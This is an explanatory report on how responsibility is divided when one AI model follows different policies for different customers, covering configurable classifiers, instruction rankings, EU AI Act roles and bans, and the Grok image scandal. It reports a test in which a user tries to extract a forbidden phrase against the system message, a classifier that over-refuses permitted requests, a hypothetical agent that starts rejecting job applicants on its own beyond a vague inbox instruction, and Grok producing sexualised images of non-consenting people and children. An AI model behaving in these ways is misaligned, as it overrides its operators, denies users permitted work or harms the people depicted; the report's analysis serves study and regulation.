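# Who is responsible when one AI model is configured to follow opposite rules

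## One set of weights, many configurations, and the parties who can be held responsible

A general-purpose AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay the same afterwards, whoever runs the file. Companies almost always add standing instructions, filters, documents and permissions, which together make up the model's configuration. By changing the configuration, they can make the same weights follow one set of rules for one customer and the opposite set for another. Such a set of rules is a doctrine, whether it comes from a state's censors, an army's lawyers or the moderators of a hobby forum. When a model following a doctrine causes harm or a breach of the law, several organisations have usually contributed, and legislatures, courts and commercial contracts divide the responsibility among them in different ways.

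OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier released in October 2025, shows this arrangement in its simplest form. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, then returns a verdict on the content under that policy, along with its reasoning. The customer chooses the policy and provides it at run time. Older moderation classifiers do not take a policy as input. Their makers train them on thousands of examples labelled under one fixed policy and have to retrain them when the policy changes.

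Suppose someone posts instructions for getting unlimited health in a video game. A forum for competitive players has a policy that forbids explaining cheats. A forum for people who modify single-player games has one that welcomes such explanations and forbids only attacks on members who cheat. If the model applies both policies correctly, it flags the post on the first forum and clears it on the second, using the same weights. In sample code that UC San Diego publishes for its own AI service, the policy is in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the model returns a 1 or a 0, and a few ordinary lines of the application's code then use that result to block or allow the request.

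### How reliably the verdict follows the policy

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on gpt-oss-safeguard. They held the policy and the requested operation fixed and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund was allowed while a delegation was active and forbidden after it was withdrawn. The model judged all 160 test inputs correctly. A rival model, which uses a fixed list of harm categories that policy text can't change, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. On a harder set of 1,215 requests from public access-control software, gpt-oss-safeguard was right 84.2% of the time, and in most of its errors it refused requests that the rules allowed.

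Contrary policies are harder to follow. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with policies from settings such as medical education and strict family protection, so that nearly every image was acceptable under one set of policies and forbidden under another. Models earned points only for handling the change of policy on the same image. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, averaged 50.6 out of 100, and Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety filter, averaged 1.6. Models also make more mistakes when rules have exceptions, which matters because real doctrines have many. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone and in 35.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions.

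The reason a model departs from its policy is more informative than how often it does so. In an experiment for *LPG* (2026), researchers took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A small general model with reasoning switched on changed its verdict 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for policy checking, did so only 36% of the time. In the other cases, its verdict cannot have depended on the deleted rule. A model's written reasons are a poor guide to whether its verdict depended on a rule. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited eight language-model systems on posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and found that explicit definitions in the prompt changed the justifications more than the decisions.

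A model can reach a wrong verdict by correctly applying a bad policy, in which case the obvious person to question is the policy's author. It can also reach one by departing from a good policy because of something it learned in training. Then the people to question are whoever trained it and whoever deployed it without testing it on that policy.

A model's willingness to follow contrary policies is a product of training. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on identical posts with opposite labels, each correct under a different policy. They expanded each starting policy into as many as 25 variants, from very permissive to very strict, so that the model could not succeed by applying a single idea of harm. The method did not depend on whether any of the policies was wise. A developer who trains a model this way may not know which policies a customer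 will bring, but can foresee that customers will bring contrary ones.

### The layers of configuration

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a deployed product as fixed weights inside a wrapper of prompts, filters, tools, memory and decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word). Who controls the wrapper depends on where the weights run. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The table lists the layers from the host inwards; "integrator" means the firm that builds a product on the model, and "deployer" means the organisation that puts the product into use.

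| Layer | Who normally controls it: hosted model | Who normally controls it: downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting filters that screen requests and answers | Model developer or cloud host | Whoever runs the server, who can leave them out |
| Highest-ranking instructions | Model developer | Whoever runs the server |
| The product's system prompt, with any policy text | Integrator | Integrator |
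| Retrieved documents and stored memory | Integrator builds the store; deployer often fills it | The same |
| Tool permissions, such as access to email or payments | Integrator connects the tools; deployer grants access; host may set limits | Integrator and deployer |
| Decoding settings | Integrator, within the host's limits | Whoever runs the server |
| Personal settings and messages | User | User |

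The top two rows matter most. A developer that hosts its model can add a filter overnight or cut off a customer. OpenAI can't do either to other people's copies of gpt-oss-safeguard, because it published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. The integrator has the opposite problem. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) makes a complaint shared by many business customers, that the safety rules built into models follow principles that the supplier wrote, often vaguely, and that the organisations using the models do not control.

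Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that firms along the supply chain can add their own system prompts without seeing each other's, and that end users see none of them. In some chains, no single party is well placed to know all the instructions behind an answer. An integrator may then be held responsible for an effect that its prompt produced only in combination with someone else's.

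The party that controls a layer does not always write its contents. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, with input from outside groups including Common Sense Media (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). OpenAI called the policies a starting point and said that the firms building products were best placed to understand their own risks. On that account, the integrator is responsible for choosing the rules, though a court need not accept a supplier's description of its own role.

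Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so it does not count as configuration. Lin explains that it alters the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Deleting a prompt restores the earlier behaviour, but undoing fine-tuning means going back to the earlier weights file. Fine-tuning can also weaken the original developer's safety training, which is one reason *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* recommends extra protection for fine-tuned models.

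Some cases are borderline. CoPE is a small file of extra weights that runs on top of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. It leaves Google's file unchanged but alters the arithmetic behind every answer, so it makes sense to count this as fine-tuning. Some hosts also fine-tune models on their own servers using training examples that customers submit. The customer decides what the model should learn and the host makes the change, so both can have taken part in modifying the model even when only one company ever holds the file.

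### The order of authority among instructions

Instructions from different layers can conflict, and developers train models to rank them. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the ranking a chain of command, in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to the December 2025 edition, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" here means the integrator, the customer who builds on OpenAI's model. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) expects the model to obey integrators and users except in particular categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

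OpenAI pairs the ranking with a view of who is to blame. The first edition, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, lets the integrator and the user decide whatever its rules do not, and the integrator's instruction prevails if they disagree. It also says the model should answer a person who says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. If that person turns out to be a shoplifter, OpenAI regards this as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model, and it may act against the user's account under its usage policies.

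Anthropic's constitution, which serves the same purpose for its Claude models, ranks Anthropic above "operators", its word for integrators, and operators in general above users. Within Anthropic's usage policy, an operator may change Claude's defaults, restrict what it does or expand what users may ask for, but cannot lift a short list of absolute prohibitions. By accepting the policy, the operator takes on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on its own platform. Others further down the chain can still be responsible, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies both to companies that build on Claude, directly or through cloud resellers, and to the end users of their products.

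Models learn to rank instructions this way in training, and the ranking can fail. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, so that the company hosting the model and the company building on it could each set guardrails at its own level. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's technical report, describes a test in which the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user's message tried to get the phrase out of it. The larger model obeyed the system message in 72.8% of trials and the smaller in 51.2%, both worse than the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI had fine-tuned them. OpenAI advises against using these classifiers to talk to the public. An integrator who did so anyway, with a system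 prompt as the only safeguard, would be relying on a mechanism whose failure rate OpenAI had published.

### Five parties, and a word that misleads

A filter for a school message board could involve five parties. Google, which trained Gemma 2, is the model developer. Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, is the modifier because it changed the model's behaviour by further training. The integrator is a software firm that writes the school policy, connects the classifier to the message board and sells the result. The school district that runs the board is the deployer, and a pupil who posts there is a user. The firm and the school are invented for this example. Any of the first four parties might do the hosting or buy it from a cloud company.

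The word "deployer" often causes confusion. In everyday technical writing it usually means the integrator, the firm that builds an application on a model, and Neumann and colleagues use it that way. The EU's AI Act calls that firm a provider and uses "deployer" for the body that uses a system under its own authority, here the school district. A contract that makes "the deployer" responsible for testing may therefore refer to a different organisation from the one a statute means by the same word.

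One company can also hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, modified it to make gpt-oss-safeguard, and uses the in-house tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled on in its own products, including the video generator Sora 2. In other cases, the positions are held by people who never meet. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that someone can fine-tune a general model without knowing how its builder made it, and that the builder may not know what the fine-tuning is for. They conclude that regulators should target particular uses and the whole chain of organisations behind each use, because rules aimed at the model alone tend to be broad and shallow. The argument fits gpt-oss-safeguard well, since a regulator could not tell from inspecting its weights whether the next policy someone gives it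 will be lawful. It fits less well when the harm comes from a defect in the weights, because every integrator inherits the defect and few can repair it.

### A duty, a debt and a promise

Responsibility can mean any of three kinds of obligation. The first is a duty to a regulator. A statute requires a company to assess risks, keep records or avoid a forbidden practice, and an authority can fine it for failing to, even if nobody was harmed. The second is a duty to compensate a victim for an injury. For a court to order compensation, the victim generally has to show a link between the injury and what the defendant did or supplied, and often fault or a defect as well. The third is a promise under a contract or licence, such as a usage policy. Normally only the other party can enforce it, and the usual penalty is loss of access, sometimes with damages as well.

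The school's software firm could owe any one of these without the others. If its policy text breaks a clause in a supplier's usage policy but breaks no law and hurts nobody, the only consequence may be that the supplier closes its account. If the firm fails to keep a record that the law requires, it may owe a fine even if the filter works perfectly. If the filter misses a threat against a pupil who is then attacked, the pupil's family may have a claim against the firm even if it has filed every document and kept every promise.

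Contracts can move the cost of such a claim from one company to another, for instance through an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses), but they do not normally bind the person who was hurt. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss-safeguard disclaims warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability for damage. If the school's filter had used that model and the software firm complained, OpenAI would first point to this disclaimer. The pupil never accepted the licence, so any claim by the pupil against OpenAI would depend on local negligence and product liability law.

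## EU roles: a general assistant turned into a hiring tool

The European Union's AI Act creates duties to regulators and assigns most of them by role. The provider of a high-risk AI system has the heaviest duties, and a company can become one without training a model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template, sends the prompt to the assistant, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate.

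The company that wrote the template (the firm) added some text and a little code to a product it licensed from another company (the supplier), but didn't change the model's weights. Schnurr concludes that the firm still becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) of the Act, because it changed the assistant's purpose to one that the Act treats as high-risk.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

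Article 3 of the AI Act defines the roles, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the definitions after the July 2026 changes. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The term "deployer", which covers the school district in the earlier example, excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

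"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A firm that builds the hiring tool only to fill its own vacancies can therefore be both provider and deployer. If it instead sells the tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The Act also distinguishes a general-purpose model from a general-purpose system, which is a product based on such a model that can serve many purposes. The chat assistant is a system. The high-risk rules apply to systems, while model developers have separate duties.

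Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it matches an entry in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Most entries are defined by what the system is "intended to be used" for. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

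Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions for use, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Two companies could therefore sell an assistant with the same weights, one as a writing aid and the other as a recruiter's tool for sorting applicants, and only the second product would be high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch and register the system.

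The firm's tool is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, which never covers a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Ranking applicants from their CVs fits that description closely.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification support the same conclusion. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the guidelines' examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates where the scores are the primary input to the decision. The firm also cannot rely on a recruiter's approval of the list to avoid this classification. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which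 candidates advance, even when a person remains formally responsible for the choice.

### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25 deals with companies that take over somebody else's system. Under paragraph 1, in the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

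- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service (rebranding). A contract may allocate the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

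A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed.

The firm falls under the rule on changed purpose. Schnurr stresses that the new purpose is the legal trigger, so it doesn't matter that the firm made no technical changes to the assistant. Only the rebranding rule mentions contracts. The firm might persuade the supplier to cover its losses, but nothing in the text lets it transfer the provider role back to the supplier by contract.

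Article 3 alone arguably makes the firm a provider, because the firm developed an AI system, the recruiting tool, and put it into service under its own name. Article 3 also uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that builds a system around a model, whoever made the model. On this view, Article 25(1)(c) is needed only when a company repurposes someone else's system without building a new one. The firm has the same duties either way, but the supplier has a duty to help it under Article 25(2) only if one of the Article 25(1) rules applies.

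### What the provider role adds

If the firm had bought a finished, properly assessed hiring tool, it would have only a deployer's duties, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page sets out. As a provider, it has the duties in Article 16 and in the articles that Article 16 refers to. A firm that uses its own tool has both sets of duties.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Meets the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Follows the instructions for use |
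| Before use | Completes the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system | If an employer, tells affected workers and their representatives |
| Organisation | Runs a quality management system | Assigns oversight to competent people with authority and support |
| Data | Examines the data sets behind the system for bias and gaps | Ensures that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data |
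| Records | Keeps technical documentation for 10 years, and logs under its control for at least six months | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
| Faults | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system | Monitors it, suspends use if it presents a risk, and informs the provider or distributor and the authority |
| People the system affects | Supplies the information that deployers need | Tells people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them |

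The provider must do far more than write a template. Article 9 requires it to test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. The firm might, for instance, limit how far apart the tool may rank two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, then test enough pairs to check whether the tool stays within that limit.

Article 10 is harder for the firm to satisfy because it concerns the quality of training data that the firm has never seen. The firm could argue that it trained nothing and so falls under Article 10(6), which applies the data rules only to test data when a system is developed without training techniques. A regulator could reply that the tool still relies on a model that someone trained. It is not clear from the wording whose development counts. If the regulator is right, the firm cannot show compliance without the supplier's help.

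### What the supplier still owes

When a third party becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one and supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. In June 2026, Schnurr asked for guidance on which documents and what kind of access this duty covers.

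The amendments adopted the following month require the original provider, where relevant, to hand over technical documentation sufficient for assessing compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider can still protect trade secrets, but the Act does not specify how to settle a dispute over a document that is both necessary and confidential.

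A supplier can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change its assistant into a high-risk system. If the firm ignores this restriction, it still becomes a provider and takes on every duty in the middle column of the table, but it cannot claim the supplier's help under Article 25(2). It has probably also broken the supplier's terms, so it may lose access to the assistant.

This exception is poorly drafted. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also releases the supplier from the provider role. Read literally, the exception would cancel that release too, leaving a supplier that forbade conversion worse off than one that said nothing about it. A court would probably limit the exception to cooperation and documentation, since the rest of the sentence mentions only those.

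Article 25(4) may restore some of the supplier duties that the exception removes. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the provider needs. Schnurr points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use. If it applies to them, ruling out that use does little for them, but if it doesn't, the firm that turned the assistant into a hiring tool may be unable to complete its conformity assessment.

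The July amendments extended the written agreements under Article 25(4) to cover AI models. The article exempts components published under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. A developer that openly releases the weights of a general-purpose model may therefore need written agreements with providers it does not know about.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

This report has so far assumed that the supplier's assistant was not high-risk until the firm repurposed it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cast doubt on that assumption. Paragraph 12 covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable in their instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, marketing or technical documentation. Unless those materials consistently limit the system's application or exclude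 high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. In that case, the assistant is already high-risk when the supplier sells it, before the firm repurposes it.

A disclaimer alone does not help. If a supplier's terms forbid use in hiring but its website features a recruiter using the product to sort 500 CVs, the disclaimer fails under paragraph 12. The Commission wants the provider to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that this may be a hard standard to meet. It notes that many suppliers openly mention human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions in their advertising.

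Paragraph 12 fits awkwardly with Article 25(1)(c), which covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If the supplier's marketing has already made the assistant high-risk, the firm may not be changing the assistant's category. Whether Article 25(1)(c) applies then depends on what "classified" means.

"Classified" could refer to the supplier's own classification. The draft leaves classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. On this reading, a supplier that treated its assistant as ordinary has not classified it as high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) still applies and the firm becomes the provider of the hiring tool. The supplier remains the provider of the general assistant it sells to everyone else, and may have broken the law by skipping the high-risk requirements.

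Alternatively, "classified" could refer to the assistant's correct legal status. In that case Article 25(1)(c) does not apply, and the firm is only a deployer unless something else makes it a provider. Selling the tool under its own name would make it one. The rule on substantial modification is difficult to apply because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and this supplier never carried one out. Schnurr raises the same difficulty about general-purpose systems as a whole. The firm might also be a provider directly under Article 3.

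The first reading is better. Two paragraphs later, the draft restates the rule on changed purpose and keeps the words "including a general-purpose AI system", so the Commission evidently thinks the rule still applies to such systems despite paragraph 12. Article 25(2) also releases the original provider only for the specific system that changed hands, so there can be two providers, each responsible for a different system. The practical result for the firm is much the same on most routes. Paragraph 12 mainly affects the supplier, which could no longer advertise to recruiters while leaving all the high-risk duties to its customers.

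That is a reasonable aim, since the supplier knows things about the assistant that the firm cannot find out. But a supplier cannot easily carry out a conformity assessment for every use in Annex III, from exam marking to asylum claims, and the obvious way to avoid these assessments is to exclude all high-risk uses in every document it publishes. A consistent exclusion would probably also count as a clear statement that nobody may convert the assistant into a high-risk system, which ends the supplier's duty to help under Article 25(2). Paragraph 12 could therefore leave firms that convert it anyway with less help.

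It would also mean that the new list of documents and access matters for few general assistants under Article 25(1)(c). A supplier that excludes high-risk uses probably owes no cooperation, and one that does not exclude them is itself the provider of a high-risk system. The list would matter more for narrower products, such as a meeting transcriber whose maker never mentioned hiring.

The guidelines are not binding even in their final form, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

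### Informal use, changed settings and agents

In the recruiting example, someone deliberately built a tool, but Schnurr also describes an employer that licenses the assistant for all its employees. HR staff rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to systematically compare skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and raises the same doubt about university teachers who generate sample answers and then grade students' work by hand.

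The definition of intended purpose favours the employer because it refers to the provider's own documents, and no document changes when a recruiter pastes a CV into a chat window. A written instruction from the head of HR to run every application through the assistant would look much more like the firm's template.

The Article 6(3) exemption also depends on the kind of output. A plain summary may qualify as a preparatory task, although one that omits a candidate's qualification can lead to rejection just as a low rank can. A comparison of candidates is closer to profiling, which would rule out the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

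The employer is the provider if it has modified the assistant's purpose. If it has not, but the supplier's marketing fails the test in paragraph 12, the supplier is the provider and the employer is a deployer. If the employer has not modified the purpose and the marketing passes the test, there is no high-risk system, and Article 26 does not oblige anyone to tell applicants that an AI system is involved.

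Schnurr argues that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, against the Act's principle of proportionate regulation. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published the paper, lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave the series support or input, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views. The concern is fair for summaries but weaker for comparisons. With a higher threshold, an employer could have its recruiters ask for a ranking one vacancy at a time and get much the same result as the firm's tool produces, without any of the testing.

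Changing the settings raises a different problem, because the system is already high-risk. In another of Schnurr's cases, a retailer buys an assessed screening tool, then uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. These changes may alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. For example, giving more weight to unbroken employment would count against applicants who took time off to care for children.

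The vendor most likely remains the provider here. It built the controls, so it had every reason to foresee that customers would use them, and a change that the vendor foresaw in the conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. The retailer remains a deployer and has to follow the instructions for use. If it sets a value outside the range the vendor assessed, it risks becoming the provider. The law is unclear when the vendor offered a slider from 0 to 100 but tested the tool at only one position.

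Schnurr thinks the retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it went further and also used the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, fed it attendance records and performance reviews, and added a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Promotion decisions come under a separate entry in Annex III, and a video feature that read emotions could fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

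A revised system prompt may or may not count as a substantial modification. Schnurr lists "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risk profile, but does not work through an example. If the firm edits its own template, it is already the provider, so the only question is whether it needs a new conformity assessment. Asking for the shortlist in alphabetical order within each band should not require one. Telling the assistant to prefer graduates of certain universities might, because it could affect the tool's accuracy and bias. Using the template for promotions would change the tool's purpose.

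A customer who makes the edit may become the provider. An HR manager with access to the prompt could cause this in an afternoon without realizing it.

The length of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its legal effect. The tool's own explanations may also be misleading, as Chance and Chang's audit suggests, so whoever makes the edit has to rerun the tests. The firm can reduce the risk by locking the template, or by assessing in advance a range of edits that customers may make. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment means fewer later changes will need a new one.

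The assistant can also change while the template stays the same. Schnurr considers a hiring-tool vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. The firm's supplier could do the same on its own servers. The firm would remain the provider of the hiring tool and would have to make sure the tool still met the requirements. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications, so the firm would be wise to put a notice period in its written agreement with the supplier.

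An AI agent is the most difficult case, because there may be no decision to use it for a high-risk purpose. Schnurr imagines a supplier that adds planning and tool use to its assistant, and a customer that connects the assistant to its own internal systems. The agent may then start contributing to such a purpose on its own. For example, an employer might tell it to keep the HR inbox under control and later find that it has been sorting applicants and sending rejections.

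Article 25(1)(c) presupposes that somebody modified the intended purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. The employer gave the agent inbox access and a vague instruction, which is some evidence against the employer, but it never chose to automate hiring. The supplier built and sold the agent's ability to act. If the supplier's materials presented the agent as suitable for almost anything, the supplier is the likelier provider under paragraph 12, because such uses are feasible and arguably foreseeable.

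The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend a classification principle to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps decide whether the agent is high-risk, but not who its provider is. If the supplier had consistently excluded hiring from the permitted uses, the agent might have no provider until the employer noticed what it was doing and let it continue.

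### Dates and missing guidance

None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems, which include hiring tools, from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Articles 16, 25 and 26 and the classification rules in Article 6.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows these technical specifications is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that a standard on quality management systems had just appeared and the rest were still in development.

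The Commission has also been late with its guidance. Article 6(5) required it to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May and does not appear to have issued a final version.

As of early December 2026, the Commission also does not appear to have published its separate guidelines on Article 25 or its guidelines on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported the plan for the Article 25 guidelines in December 2025, and a footnote in the May draft confirms that the Commission was preparing them. A Commission notice reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also promises the guidelines on substantial modification.

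A private employer may gain from launching early. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market or in service before the new date falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private firm that starts using its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The firm's own design work is mostly the prompt template, and no official guidance explains whether rewriting it would count as a significant change.

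## EU bans: emotion reading at work and sexual images of real people

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices however carefully a company tests and documents them. A firm that builds a hiring tool, by contrast, may sell it once it has done the required testing and paperwork. The maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

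Changing a system's configuration can be enough to break some of these bans. The ban on reading emotions at work, which has applied since February 2025, depends on why someone uses the system. The bans on sexual images, which have applied since 2 December 2026, can also depend on what the system can produce and how well its provider guards against misuse.

### Reading emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it.

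Suppose a port operator connects a general model that accepts video and sound to the cameras in its crane cabs. Under one system prompt, the model stops the crane if it detects signs of panic in the driver. Under another, it scores each driver's enthusiasm weekly and sends the scores to a manager. The weights, the cameras and the inference from the driver's face may be identical, but only the enthusiasm score is illegal, because the panic alarm serves a safety purpose. If the manager later used the alarm's logs to decide promotions, that would probably be prohibited too, even if the prompt had not changed.

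In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify either. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. On this reading, the ban covers an assistant that infers anger from a worker's voice, but not one that infers it from the wording of the worker's emails. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and a court could disagree.

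Under the guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A recorded call contains both voices, so the product's legality may depend on which audio channel the integrator feeds to the model. A product that tracks only customers must still meet other rules, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

The port operator is the party most obviously responsible for the enthusiasm scores. Its supplier sold a general assistant and may not know how the port uses it. The Commission nevertheless expects the provider of a general system to exclude prohibited uses in its terms, build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and act when it learns of actual misuse. It does not expect general monitoring of customers. If a crane driver complained to the supplier about the scores, the Commission would expect the supplier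 to act, for example by warning the port operator or cutting off its access, even if the terms of use already prohibited such scoring.

These expectations have a weak legal footing. The Commission's guidelines, issued two days after the ban took effect, are non-binding (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act*, 2025), and Article 5(1)(f) contains no test of safeguards. A supplier that never markets its assistant for reading workers' emotions could argue that it has not supplied a system for that purpose, even if the assistant can do it. The EU's legislators have ruled out that argument for sexual images.

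### Grok's image tool

They did so after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X. In late December 2025, X gave users a button for editing images on the site with Grok. Users could also reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users had Grok undress children in images, put them in sexual poses and sometimes depict physical harm to them.

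Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had produced appeared on 22 January 2026. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, projected from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear and underwear. Vergnolle reports the 23,000 figure as "at least" 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material, but a projection does not support "at least", and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of such material.

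On 3 January, Musk wrote on X that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In its Model Spec, OpenAI takes a similar view of a shoplifter who poses as a shopkeeper. The argument for holding the user responsible is weaker for Grok, because its users asked openly for what they wanted and the companies' own service made and published the images.

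xAI then restricted the tool in stages. On 9 January, it limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images were illegal. The same request could therefore fail in one country and succeed in another. In the middle of that month, Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photos had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

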